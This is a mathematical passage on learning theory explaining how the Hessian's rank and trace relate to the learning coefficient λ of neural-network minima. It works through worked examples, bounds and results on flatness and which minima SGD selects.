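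In their paper on *laplax*, a software package for Laplace approximations, Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) add that the evidence takes less computation to optimise than a measure of predictive quality, because it requires a determinant but no matrix inversion. They concede that tuning for predictive quality directly often gives better predictions. In their own small test, on a network fitted to a noisy sine wave, direct tuning gave the lower predictive loss in 9 of 16 comparisons and the evidence in 7. Some of the gaps were large in either direction. With the full curvature matrix, the loss was 0.90 for the evidence and 0.51 for direct tuning in one comparison, and 0.85 and 1.44 in another.

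Pal and Rai's own criticism is that the constant in the penalty depends on how the weights are scaled. The neuron that computes $c\max(0, ax)$ gives the same function with $a = c = 1$ as with $a = 10$ and $c = 0.1$, but $a^2+c^2$ rises from 2 to about 100. The non-zero eigenvalue and the prior's penalty on the weights rise in proportion. With a moderate amount of data, Pal and Rai's formula then selects α ≈ 0.5 for the first version and α ≈ 0.01 for the second. Smith and Le had already noted that a change of parameters can alter the approximate evidence even though the exact evidence stays the same. Pal and Rai's remedy is to rescale every hidden unit to a standard balance between incoming and outgoing weights before computing the curvature.

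That makes the answer consistent between rescaled copies of a network, but it does not correct the count of directions with higher-order growth. Such directions can also distort the choice of α. For $w^4$ with a Gaussian prior, the exact penalty is

$$\frac14\log n + \frac12\log\frac1\alpha + \text{constant},$$

as long as the prior is much wider than $n^{-1/4}$. Relaxing the prior from α = 1 to α = 0.01 therefore costs 2.3 in every direction of this kind. If the measured curvature there is zero, the damped formula charges nothing for the change, and the selected prior can be too weak.

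## What the rank of the Hessian does and does not determine

Half the rank $r$ of the Hessian equals λ at some minima and is less than λ at others, because the loss may still rise at higher order in the directions without curvature. René Thom's splitting lemma, from singularity theory, separates the effect of curvature from that of higher-order growth. It leads to lower and upper bounds on λ and to the exact condition under which $\lambda = r/2$. These results use the Hessian of the population loss $L$, because the theory defines λ with $L$.

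### The splitting lemma

Near a minimum $w^*$ of an analytic loss, we can change coordinates smoothly from $w$ to a pair $(u, v)$, where $u$ has $r$ components and $v$ has the other $d-r$, so that

$$L(w) = L(w^*) + \lVert u\rVert^2 + R(v).$$

The *residual function* $R$ is never negative, and at $v = 0$ both it and its first and second derivatives are zero. Cubic terms change sign when $v$ does, so if the Taylor expansion of $R$ began with them, the loss would fall below its minimum on one side. The expansion therefore begins at fourth order or later, unless $R$ is zero everywhere near the minimum.

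To prove the lemma, Muta and Imaizumi first rotate the axes so that $u$ covers the curved directions and $v$ the flat ones. For each small $v$, they then find the value of $u$ that minimizes the loss and measure $u$ from that point. Finally, they rescale $u$ by a smoothly varying amount so that the growth in $u$ becomes exactly $\lVert u\rVert^2$. The remaining term, $R(v)$, is the excess loss at the minimum for each $v$.

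Because of the second step, $R$ can differ from the loss along the flat axes. Consider the loss $(a+b^2)^2$. Its Hessian at the origin has rank 1, and $b$ is the flat direction. Along the $b$ axis, the loss is $b^4$. But for each $b$ the lowest loss is at $a = -b^2$, where it is zero, so $R = 0$. The minima form a parabola, and the straight line along the eigenvector leaves it. Measuring a network's loss along its flat eigenvectors can therefore make a curved valley with a flat floor look like one with quartic growth.

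The split form makes λ easy to calculate. The change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged, so we can measure volumes in $u$ and $v$. Let $V_R(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the $v$ with $R(v) < \varepsilon$. If $\lVert u\rVert^2$ and $R(v)$ are both below ε/2, the excess loss is below ε. Conversely, if the excess loss is below ε, so are both of its parts. The $u$ with $\lVert u\rVert^2 < \varepsilon$ fill an $r$-dimensional ball of volume $v_r\,\varepsilon^{r/2}$, and therefore

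$$v_r\left(\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^{r/2}V_R\left(\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right) \;\le\; V(\varepsilon) \;\le\; v_r\,\varepsilon^{r/2}\,V_R(\varepsilon).$$

Both outer expressions shrink like $\varepsilon^{r/2}$ times $V_R(\varepsilon)$, up to constants. Writing $\lambda_R$ for the exponent of $V_R$, we get

$$\lambda = \frac r2 + \lambda_R,$$

and the multiplicity $m$ is that of $R$.

This makes λ easy to compute for Watanabe's three-parameter network. Its loss is $(ab+c)^2 + a^2b^4$, which at the origin has curvature only in $c$. For given $a$ and $b$, the loss is lowest at $c = -ab$, which leaves $R = a^2b^4$. The exponent of $R$ is the smaller of 1/2 (from $a^2$) and 1/4 (from $b^4$). Adding 1/2 for $c$ gives λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, as Watanabe found.

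### Two bounds on λ

Since $\lambda_R$ cannot be negative, λ is at least $r/2$. Muta and Imaizumi published a rigorous proof in November 2026, noting that earlier work had sketched the idea. They argue that leaving out $R$ can only lower the loss, which enlarges the region within tolerance and so cannot raise the exponent. The theorem covers every local minimum of an analytic population loss, but it doesn't cover ReLU networks, whose loss need not be analytic. In their experiments, sampled estimates of λ roughly satisfied the bound for networks with the smooth activation GELU, but not clearly for ReLU networks.

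The upper bound uses the fact that $R$ begins at fourth order or later. Close to the minimum, $R(v)$ is therefore at most $C\lVert v\rVert^4$ for some constant $C$. The $v$ with $C\lVert v\rVert^4 < \varepsilon$ fill a ball of radius $(\varepsilon/C)^{1/4}$ in $d-r$ dimensions, whose volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{(d-r)/4}$. The true region is at least this large, so $\lambda_R$ is at most $(d-r)/4$. Together,

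$$\frac r2 \;\le\; \lambda \;\le\; \frac r2 + \frac{d-r}{4}.$$

Lucius Bushnaq derived the upper bound in 2024 with a 3 in the last denominator, and Dmitry Vaintrob improved the 3 to a 4. An older corollary gives the same bound for losses that are sums of squares. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) quotes this corollary and applies it to neural networks with polynomial activations. The right-hand side of the bound equals $(d+r)/4$, so it is smaller than $d/2$ whenever the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue.

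For a network with 1,000,000 parameters and a Hessian of rank 10,000, λ lies between 5,000 and 252,500. The upper bound is about half the maximum of 500,000 set by the parameter count, and about fifty times the lower bound. With a rank of 900,000, the range would be 450,000 to 475,000, which is narrow enough for many purposes. Trained networks tend to be closer to the first case, because most of their Hessian eigenvalues cluster near zero and a few are well above it.

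No formula that uses only $r$ and $d$ can narrow the range, because the losses $\lVert u\rVert^2$ and $\lVert u\rVert^2 + \lVert v\rVert^4$ have the same Hessian at the origin and sit at opposite ends of it. To do better, one has to look at higher derivatives. Kurumadani (2024), in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, does this for models that can represent the true distribution. Suppose that $r$ parameters change the log-likelihood at first order, and that every movement of the other $d-r$ changes it first at order $k$, in a way that the first $r$ cannot imitate. The excess loss then grows at order $2k$ in the flat directions, and

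$$\lambda = \frac12\left(r + \frac{d-r}{k}\right).$$

If we read 2λ as an effective number of parameters, each flat parameter counts as $1/k$ of a parameter. With $k = 2$ the growth is quartic and λ reaches the upper bound. As $k$ increases, λ falls towards $r/2$.

Kurumadani's example is a mixture of two binomial distributions. Each observation counts the successes in two trials, and half of the observations come from each component. The success probabilities are $\tfrac12 + \theta_1 - \theta_2$ and $\tfrac12 + \theta_2$, and the true distribution has a success probability of 1/2 throughout. Near this solution the excess loss is

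$$\theta_1^2 + 8\,\theta_2^2\,(\theta_1 - \theta_2)^2 + \text{(smaller terms)}.$$

The parameter $\theta_1$ shifts the average success probability, which changes the data distribution at first order. The parameter $\theta_2$ moves the two components apart without changing the average. It affects only the spread, and only at second order, so with $\theta_1 = 0$ the loss grows like $8\theta_2^4$. The Hessian has rank 1, $k$ is 2, and λ is ½(1 + ½) = 3/4. This is halfway between 1/2, the value if $\theta_2$ had no effect on the loss, and 1, the value for a regular model.

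The formula can fail without the condition that the first $r$ parameters cannot reproduce the effects of the others. The loss $(a+b^2)^2$ violates this condition because a change in $a$ can cancel the effect of $b$. With $k = 2$, the formula would give λ = 3/4, but the correct value is 1/2.

Muta and Imaizumi also propose using the lower bound in reverse. It is hard to read the rank off a spectrum whose eigenvalues fade gradually towards zero. Since the rank cannot exceed 2λ, an estimate of λ limits how many eigenvalues can be truly non-zero. That is useful for someone who has already run the sampler, but it makes the rank depend on the slow computation it was supposed to replace. (Soft counts, in which each eigenvalue contributes at most 1, also stay below 2λ.)

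### When λ is exactly half the rank

λ equals $r/2$ exactly when $R$ is zero throughout a neighbourhood of the minimum. If $R$ is zero, all $v$ near the minimum are equally good, $V_R$ does not shrink and $\lambda_R$ = 0. If an analytic $R$ is positive anywhere nearby, it can vanish only on a set of zero volume. $V_R(\varepsilon)$ then shrinks to nothing as ε does, so $\lambda_R$ is positive.

The condition $R = 0$ means that the minima near $w^*$ form a smooth surface of dimension $d-r$, which may curve, as the parabola does. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this condition can fail: the loss can be locally quartic in some direction, or the set of minima can cross itself.

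Graziani gives a test that requires only first derivatives, for losses that are the squared distance between the model's function and a target the model can reach. At a perfect fit, the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of that function with respect to the parameters, has the same rank $r$ as the Hessian. If the Jacobian keeps this rank at all nearby parameters, the constant-rank theorem gives coordinates in which the function depends on exactly $r$ parameters, and linearly. The loss is then quadratic in those parameters and constant in the rest, so λ = $r/2$ and $m = 1$. Since a small enough change in the parameters cannot lower the Jacobian's rank, we only need to check that $r$ is the highest rank it reaches anywhere in the model.

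In Graziani's polynomial networks, this condition holds where symmetries account for all of the flat directions. There, λ = $D/2$, where $D$ is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the symmetries. This holds even if the set of functions the network can express crosses itself at the target. In one example with $D = 8$, three separate families of parameters represent the function at such a crossing, and λ is 4, as it is at ordinary points. Each parameter in a family lies on a single smooth branch, so its neighbourhood does not contain the other families. If the rank at a parameter drops to some $r$ below $D$, λ is at most $(D+r)/4$, which is less than $D/2$. This bound is tighter than the general upper bound because it leaves out symmetry directions, which cannot add to λ. For a network with a million parameters and a thousand symmetry directions, however, it is lower by only 250.

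The polynomial network that computes $b(ax)^p$ shows how low λ can go when the rank of the Hessian drops. Let the target be zero, so that the loss is proportional to $a^{2p}b^2$. At a minimum where $b = 0$ and $a \neq 0$, the rank is 1 and λ is 1/2. At a minimum where $a = 0$ and $b \neq 0$, the rank is 0 for any $p \geq 2$, and λ is $1/(2p)$. λ is therefore 0.25 for $p = 2$ and 0.05 for $p = 10$, although in both cases the Hessian is the zero matrix and the network computes the zero function.

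### Ranks that mislead

The loss $x^2y^2$ is the simplest example of a set of minima that crosses itself, with minima along both axes. At a point $(a, 0)$ with $a \neq 0$, the second derivative in $y$ is $2a^2$ and the others are zero. The Hessian therefore has rank 1, the loss is quadratic across a line of minima, and λ is 1/2. At the origin, where the axes cross, all second derivatives vanish and the rank is 0, but λ is still 1/2. The multiplicity rises from 1 to 2, which lowers the free energy by $\log\log n$, or about 2.6 with a million examples. Half the rank therefore equals λ at minima away from the crossing, but is 0 at the crossing. Near the crossing, a computed rank also depends on the numerical cut-off, because at $a = 0.001$ the only non-zero eigenvalue is 0.000002.

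The Hessian's rank at nearby minima can give an upper bound on λ at the crossing. Any ball around the crossing contains smaller balls around other minima with the same loss, and it has at least as much low-loss volume as any of them. So λ at a minimum is at most λ at any equally good minimum sufficiently close to it. If the minima around one of those neighbours form a smooth surface, and the loss grows quadratically in every direction away from it, half the rank there is an upper bound. For $x^2y^2$ the bound is 1/2, which is the exact value. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) develops this approach for statistical models, with mixtures of binomials and reduced-rank regression as examples. The bound depends on the neighbour chosen, so trying several can tighten it.

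A minimum with lower Hessian rank can also have a higher λ. The loss $w_1^4 + w_2^4 + w_3^4 + w_4^4$ has rank 0 at its minimum, and each of its four directions contributes 1/4 to λ, so λ = 1. The loss $x^2$, in a model with three additional free parameters, has rank 1 and λ = 1/2. Judged by Hessian rank, the first minimum is simpler, but with a million examples its penalty $\lambda\log n$ is 13.8, against 6.9 for the second.

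A minimum of rank $r_1$ certainly has a larger λ than one of rank $r_2$ in the same model if its lower bound, $r_1/2$, exceeds the other's upper bound, $(d+r_2)/4$, that is, if $r_1 > (d+r_2)/2$. With a million parameters and $r_2$ = 10,000, $r_1$ would have to exceed 505,000. A smaller difference in rank does not establish which minimum has the larger λ without further information about $R$.

### Reduced-rank regression

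Muta and Imaizumi compare rank and λ in a small linear network for which both have exact values. The model multiplies three inputs by a 2 × 3 matrix $V$ and the result by a 10 × 2 matrix $U$, so it has two hidden units and 26 parameters. The correct map $T$ copies the first input to the first output and sets all other outputs to zero. $T$ has rank 1, so one hidden unit is enough. With uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, the loss is the sum of the squared entries of $UV - T$, so no data need to be sampled. Muta and Imaizumi compute the Hessian eigenvalues directly in double precision.

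In each of the three perfect solutions studied, only the first hidden unit contributes to the output. The second unit has zero input weights but nonzero output weights in the first solution, nonzero input weights but zero output weights in the second, and zero input and output weights in the third.

A small change in the parameters alters the product by $(\delta U)V + U(\delta V)$. The first term can reach $10\cdot\mathrm{rank}(V)$ dimensions and the second $3\cdot\mathrm{rank}(U)$, with an overlap of $\mathrm{rank}(U)\cdot\mathrm{rank}(V)$. At a perfect fit, the Hessian rank is the number of dimensions that remain after subtracting the overlap:

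| Solution | rank of $U$ | rank of $V$ | Hessian rank $r$ | $r/2$ | λ | Upper bound $(d+r)/4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output weights only | 2 | 1 | 10 + 6 − 2 = 14 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Input weights only | 1 | 2 | 20 + 3 − 2 = 21 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 11.75 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 10 + 3 − 1 = 12 | 6 | 7 | 9.5 |

Near each of the first two solutions, the minima form a smooth surface and the loss rises quadratically in every direction away from it, so λ is half the rank of the Hessian. All three solutions compute the same function, but λ is much larger at the second than at the first. At the second solution, changing any of the idle unit's ten output weights raises the loss, whereas at the first, only changes to its three input weights do.

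At the third solution, λ exceeds half the rank by 1. After a suitable change of coordinates, the loss there consists of 12 squares plus a residual that involves only the second hidden unit. Let $p$ be the nine components of its output weights that the first unit cannot compensate for, and $q$ the two such components of its input weights. The unit adds the product of $p$ and $q$ to the network's map, so up to constant factors the residual is

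$$R = \lVert p\rVert^2\,\lVert q\rVert^2.$$

Changing only $p$ or only $q$ leaves the loss at zero, but changing both raises it at fourth order. For a fixed $p$ that is not close to zero, the loss is within the tolerance $\varepsilon$ if $q$ lies in a disc of radius $\sqrt\varepsilon/\lVert p\rVert$, whose area is proportional to $\varepsilon$. Averaging over $p$ changes only the constant, so $\lambda_R = 1$ and $\lambda = 6 + 1 = 7$. The region where $p$ is small and $q$ varies contributes no more volume than this, because all nine components of $p$ would have to be small at once.

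Most of the low-loss volume around the third solution therefore consists of networks whose second unit has sizeable output weights and input weights near zero. These networks resemble the first solution, which explains why the two solutions have the same λ. The bounds on λ at the third solution are consistent with this. Giving the idle unit small output weights produces an equally good solution with Hessian rank 14, so λ is at most 7 by the neighbour bound. The Hessian rank at the third solution itself is 12, so λ is at least 6. Judged by rank alone, the third solution would seem simpler than the first, and a penalty based on rank would be too small by $\log n$, or 13.8 with a million examples.

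In one application, however, the rank gives a tighter bound than 2λ. Muta and Imaizumi bound how many noticeably different loss functions the parameters near a perfect solution can produce, at a resolution that is not too fine, and use this to bound the generalisation gap. Their proof first obtains a bound with exponent $r$, then replaces $r$ with 2λ, which is at least as large. At the third solution, $r$ is 12 and 2λ is 14.

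A second example in the paper has three weight matrices, with widths 5, 3, 2 and 1, and a target of zero. Each solution sets one matrix to zero and the other two to identity matrices, padded with zeros to fit. The loss depends to second order on two of the zero matrix's weights if it is the last matrix, three if it is the middle one, and five if it is the first. Near each solution, the zero-loss set is smooth and the loss grows quadratically in every direction perpendicular to it, so λ is half the number of these weights, or 1, 3/2 and 5/2 respectively. The paper gives 1/2 for the first of these, but its own formula gives 1, and 1/2 would violate the rank bound.

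### Exact ranks in deep linear networks

Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, derive the rank of the Hessian for linear networks of any depth. For the squared error, they split the Hessian into an outer-product part, which comes from the first derivatives of the network's outputs, and a functional part, which comes from the second derivatives. In a linear network, the functional part is zero when the errors are uncorrelated with the inputs. This happens at a perfect fit, and also at the best linear fit to noisy data if no layer is too narrow to express that fit.

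Let $s$ be the number of independent inputs, $K$ the number of outputs and $q$ the smallest of $s$, $K$ and the hidden widths. If every weight matrix has the largest rank its shape allows, the outer-product part has rank

$$q\,(s + K - q).$$

This number is also the dimension of the set of $K \times s$ matrices of rank $q$. A linear network computes a single such matrix, however many layers it has, so the Hessian rank is the number of degrees of freedom of the function and does not depend on how many redundant parameters the network has.

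One test network has 64 inputs, hidden layers of 50, 20, 20 and 20 units, and 10 outputs, for a total of 5,200 weights. At the best fit, the Hessian rank is 10 · 64 = 640. If the products of the weight matrices also have the largest possible rank, the Jacobian has maximum rank, the nearby minima form a smooth manifold, and λ is half the Hessian rank, or 320. Half the parameter count would be 2,600.

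Away from a minimum, the functional part adds to the Hessian's rank. Singh and colleagues prove an upper bound on the rank of the whole Hessian and find in experiments that the actual rank is $2qM - Lq^2 + q(s+K)$, where $M$ is the total number of hidden units and $L$ the number of weight matrices. For the same network, this formula gives 2,440. A rank measured early in training can therefore be nearly four times the rank at the minimum, which is the only one of the two that bounds λ.

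The full-rank assumption fails in the reduced-rank example because the product of $U$ and $V$ must equal a map of rank 1, and if both had rank 2, so would their product. With $q = 2$, the formula would give 2(3 + 10 − 2) = 22, but the Hessian ranks there are 14, 21 and 12. Singh and colleagues prove that continuous-time gradient descent never changes the rank of a weight matrix in finite time if the weight matrices are square, the starting point is balanced and the classes are centred. The limit can still have a lower rank, and a network approaching such a limit has small eigenvalues that become zero only when training is complete.

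Non-linear networks raise the same difficulty. In tanh networks, Singh and colleagues observe many tiny eigenvalues that are not exactly zero, so a rank computed to machine precision comes out too high. For a ReLU network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 units, they kept only as many eigenvectors as the formula for linear networks gives, and reproduced the Hessian with an error of 0.002%. The linear formula is therefore a good guide to how many eigenvalues are substantial, but it does not determine how many are non-zero, which is what the bounds on λ require.

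How much a tiny eigenvalue matters depends on the loss tolerance. Bushnaq and colleagues use the loss $c^2w^2 + w^4$ with a small $c$. Unless $c$ is exactly zero, the rank is 1 and λ is 1/2, but at larger tolerances the quartic term dominates and the volume shrinks with an exponent of 1/4. The two terms are equal at $w = c$, so the exponent changes at a loss of about $c^4$. The paper gives $c^{1/4}$, which does not follow from the loss. With $c = 0.1$, an experiment that never resolves losses below 0.0001 would measure an exponent near 1/4, although λ is 1/2.

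With ReLU, automatic differentiation can also miss curvature. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) gives the example of the average of $\max(0, x-w)$ over normally distributed $x$. For almost every $x$, the second derivative with respect to $w$ is zero, so software that averages these derivatives returns zero. But the average is smooth, and its second derivative at $w = 0$ is about 0.4, because changing $w$ moves the kink across the data. With squared error, this problem disappears at a perfect fit, because the missing term is multiplied by the prediction error, which is zero there. Without a perfect fit, the computed Hessian can have the wrong rank however many samples are used.

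### Zero eigenvalues that symmetry forces

Part of the Hessian's rank deficiency follows from the architecture alone. Any continuous symmetry, such as the rescaling of a ReLU unit described earlier, moves a minimum along a curve. The gradient is zero everywhere on this curve, so the curve's tangent is an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue zero. Each independent symmetry direction lowers the largest possible rank by one.

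This argument fails for rescaling wherever the gradient is nonzero. It holds everywhere for symmetries that add a fixed vector to the parameters. Classifiers trained with cross-entropy have such symmetries, because adding the same number to all output scores leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. We can therefore add the same constant to all the outgoing weights of any unit in the last hidden layer without affecting the loss. Arjevani shows that the Hessian therefore has at least as many zero eigenvalues as that layer has units, at any stage of training.

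For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases, Singh and colleagues prove, under mild conditions on the data, that the Hessian at a perfect fit has at least one zero eigenvalue per active hidden unit. This matches each unit's one rescaling symmetry. A network with 64 inputs, 100 active hidden units and 10 outputs has 7,400 weights, so the Hessian's rank is at most 7,300. Singh and colleagues expect this bound to be loose.

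Arjevani finds that symmetry directions usually make up a vanishing share of the zero eigenvalues. In one example, a three-layer ReLU network learns to add up the positive parts of its inputs. With 100 inputs and 100 units in each hidden layer, it has 20,301 parameters. At a family of perfect solutions, the Hessian has at least 10,200 zero eigenvalues, and only 200 of them come from symmetries. Most of the others arise because the first layer already computes the positive parts and the second layer's weights are all positive, so the second layer's ReLUs never cut anything off. The output then depends only on the 100 column sums of the second weight matrix, which leaves 9,900 directions in which the matrix's 10,000 entries can vary freely. This freedom depends on ReLU being exactly linear for positive inputs. Throughout a region of parameters where the second layer's weights and biases are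 positive, Arjevani finds zero eigenvalues of this kind that disappear when GELU replaces ReLU.

The data can also create free directions. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that if the activations entering a layer are linearly dependent across the data set, some changes to the layer's weights have no effect on any example. If the activations of 100 units span only 60 dimensions and the next layer has 50 units, there are 40 · 50 = 2,000 such directions. Linear dependence among the gradients that flow back to a layer also produces zero eigenvalues.

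Counting these directions gives an upper bound on the rank, but they may not all be free at once. The idle hidden unit in the third regression solution has zero activation, which frees its output weights, and receives zero gradient, which frees its input weights. These 13 weights and the rescaling of the first unit account for the 14 flat directions among the 26. If all 14 could vary at once without raising the loss, λ would be (26 − 14)/2 = 6. It is 7 because the unit affects the output once both sets of weights move away from zero.

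## Why the trace of the Hessian measures something else

The Hessian rank counts the curved directions at a minimum and ignores how strongly each one curves. The trace adds up the curvatures and ignores how many directions share them:

$$\operatorname{Tr}(H) = h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_d.$$

Many researchers suspect that networks at flat minima make fewer errors on new data, and the trace of the Hessian is one of their standard measures of flatness. The trace is the sum of the curvatures, so one direction with curvature 100 contributes as much as a hundred directions with curvature 1. It describes how much the loss rises at one level of parameter noise, while λ describes how the volume of low-loss parameters scales with the loss tolerance. The trace can change while λ stays fixed, and vice versa.

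### The average loss rise under noise

Add independent Gaussian noise $u$ with variance σ² to every parameter at a minimum $w^*$. The first-order term of the Taylor expansion vanishes because the slope is zero, and the third-order terms average to zero because the noise is symmetric. In the quadratic term, each $u_i^2$ averages σ². The expected loss therefore rises by

$$\mathbb{E}[L(w^*+u)] - L(w^*) = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{Tr}(H) + \text{(terms of order } \sigma^4).$$

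Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, tested this on fine-tuned networks. They averaged the loss over 100 noise samples at each of several noise levels, and the trace predicted the rise in loss with an error below 3%.

The same formula puts the trace into PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the expected loss on new data of a network with randomly perturbed parameters. Noise of variance σ² raises the training loss by about $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{Tr}(H)$. The bound also charges for the information that training has put into the parameters. This charge is proportional to $\rho^2/(\sigma^2 n)$, where ρ is the distance the parameters have moved from their starting point. More noise increases the loss but reduces the charge for information. At the best σ², the two together are proportional to

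$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(H)\,\rho^2}{n}}.$$

Zhang, Li and Ju prove a bound of this form, but they use the largest trace anywhere in the allowed parameter region, on test data as well as training data.

The sampler that estimates λ also adds noise, but the loss itself limits how far that noise spreads. Near a quadratic minimum, and without the pull towards $w^*$, the sampled parameters have variance $1/(th_i)$ in direction $i$. That direction then raises the average loss by $\tfrac12h_i\cdot 1/(th_i) = 1/(2t)$, which adds exactly ½ to the estimate of λ whatever the curvature. Under noise of equal size in every direction, by contrast, a direction with curvature 100 contributes a hundred times as much as one with curvature 1. (If the pull is strong enough, it makes the sampler's noise nearly equal in all directions and the estimate becomes proportional to the trace. The next section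 derives this regime.)

### The same λ at very different traces

Take again the simplest linear network, which multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and let it learn to return the input unchanged. Its loss is $(ab-1)^2$, and its minima form the curve $ab = 1$. At any of them, the Hessian is

$$H = 2\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 1\\ 1 & a^2\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0 and $2(a^2+b^2)$. The trace is 4 at $a = 1$ and about 200 at $a = 10$. But the curve is a clean valley and the Hessian has rank 1, so λ = 1/2 throughout.

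Noise with σ = 0.1 raises the expected loss by 0.02 at $a = 1$ and by 1.0 at $a = 10$. The strip of parameters with loss below a small ε is about seven times narrower at $a = 10$. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 makes the strip ten times narrower at both points, so the ratio stays at seven. This factor changes the free energy by log 7, or about 2, regardless of the number of examples.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, turned this freedom into a general argument against measures of flatness. They apply the rescaling symmetry of ReLU units to a whole network with one hidden layer, multiplying the first layer's weights by α and dividing the second layer's by α. Second derivatives with respect to the first layer shrink by α², and those with respect to the second layer grow by α². If the two layers contribute $T_1$ and $T_2$ to the trace, the rescaled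 network has

$$\operatorname{Tr}(H_\alpha) = \frac{T_1}{\alpha^2} + \alpha^2T_2.$$

Unless the Hessian is zero, choosing a suitable α can make the trace as large as we like. The rescaled network makes the same predictions, so the trace alone cannot determine how well a network generalises.

In deeper networks, rescaling can raise most of the non-zero eigenvalues at once without changing the Hessian's rank or λ. Dinh and colleagues prove that it can push at least r − m eigenvalues above any chosen level, where r is the rank and m is the number of weights in the smallest layer. If the rank is 10,000 and the smallest layer has 1,000 weights, that is at least 9,000 eigenvalues.

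Dinh and colleagues also criticise volume as a measure of flatness, but their criticism doesn't apply to λ, which is defined using only parameters in a small ball around the minimum. They show that in these networks the connected region of parameters with loss within ε of a minimum has infinite volume, provided neither layer is zero. The loss $(ab-1)^2$ has the same problem, since its low-loss strip follows the curve $ab = 1$ to infinity.

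PAC-Bayes bounds can be less sensitive to rescaling than the trace alone, because they multiply the trace by a squared distance. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, use the size of the parameters as the distance and argue that simple rescalings which reduce the trace often increase this size. But the two do not always change in opposite directions. For $(ab-1)^2$, the squared size is $a^2+b^2$ and the trace at any minimum is exactly twice that, so moving along the minima from $a = 1$ to $a = 10$ multiplies both by about 50.

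### Different values of λ at the same trace

The following three losses in two parameters all have Hessian trace 2 at the origin. The areas are for the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1.

| Loss | Eigenvalues | Average loss rise at σ = 0.1 | Area with loss below 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$, with $y$ free | 2, 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0400 | 1/2 |
| $x^2 + y^4$ | 2, 0 | 0.0103 | 0.0035 | 3/4 |
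| $\tfrac12x^2 + \tfrac12y^2$ | 1, 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0006 | 1 |

Noise barely distinguishes them, but the areas differ by a factor of more than 60, and the gap widens at stricter tolerances.

The full list of eigenvalues would tell the round bowl from $x^2$, but not $x^2$ from $x^2+y^4$.

A positive trace therefore says very little about λ. It implies that at least one direction is curved, so λ lies between 1/2 and $d/2$, which for a million parameters means between 0.5 and 500,000. Knowing the largest eigenvalue $h_{\max}$ as well helps a little. The trace is at most $r\,h_{\max}$, and λ is at least $r/2$, so

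$$\lambda \ge \frac{\operatorname{Tr}(H)}{2h_{\max}}.$$

If the Hessian has a trace of 1,000 and a largest eigenvalue of 10, λ is at least 50. This bound depends on the trace only through its ratio to the largest eigenvalue, so multiplying the Hessian by a positive constant does not change it.

### Which minimum training picks

Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, offers a fair reply to anyone who rejects the trace on the rescaling argument alone. Rescaling can also change the size and direction of the gradient arbitrarily, yet gradient descent works well in practice. Since nobody changes the parameterisation during training, Granziol considers it an open question whether the Hessian trace of an ordinary trained network predicts generalisation.

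Training noise can also favour particular copies of a network. For $(ab-1)^2$, one can follow this step by step. Let $e = ab-1$ be the error, and take a gradient step of size $s$, which changes $a$ to $a - 2sbe$ and $b$ to $b - 2sae$. The imbalance $a^2-b^2$ becomes

$$(a^2-b^2)(1-4s^2e^2).$$

The imbalance would never change with infinitely small steps, but with finite, moderate steps it shrinks as long as the error is not zero. Ordinary gradient descent therefore stops balancing once it fits the target. If we add new random noise to the target at every step, the error never settles at zero, so the balancing continues and the parameters drift along the curve of minima towards $a = b = 1$, where the trace is smallest. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, analyses this effect in detail and finds similar balancing in models with more layers and non-linear activations.

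Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, prove more generally that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with noisy labels converges to a stationary point of the training loss plus a penalty on sharp minima. At small learning rates, the penalty amounts to the trace. At large learning rates, it weights large eigenvalues more heavily than small ones, so it is no longer simply the trace. According to *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023), SGD with label noise reaches zero loss and then moves in the direction that reduces the trace fastest.

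This preference makes the trace less arbitrary but does not make it a better measure of λ. As training noise moves the parameters of $(ab-1)^2$ along the minima $ab = 1$ from $a = 10$ to $a = 1$, the trace falls from about 200 to 4, while λ stays at 1/2.

More recent work shows that SGD does not always pick a minimum with a low trace. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) exactly solve a deep linear network with noisy labels, assuming that SGD with small steps picks the minimum where gradients vary least between batches. That minimum has the lowest trace if the label noise is equally strong in all outputs, but it can have an arbitrarily high trace if the noise is uneven.

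For example, take a network with two hidden units and two outputs that must copy two uncorrelated inputs with unit variance. The lowest trace of any perfect solution is 8. Xu and colleagues' formula gives a trace of 8 when both outputs have the same noise variance, about 19 when one variance is a hundredth of the other, and about 146 when it is a ten-thousandth. All these solutions have a Hessian of rank 4 and λ = 2, because both weight matrices must be invertible to copy the inputs. In experiments with non-linear networks, including transformers, they also found that more uneven label noise led to a higher trace.

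Which measure of sharpness training reduces also depends on the optimiser. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) finds that under label noise, Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, reduces a different measure than SGD does. Evidence that SGD lowers the trace therefore does not automatically apply to networks trained with Adam.

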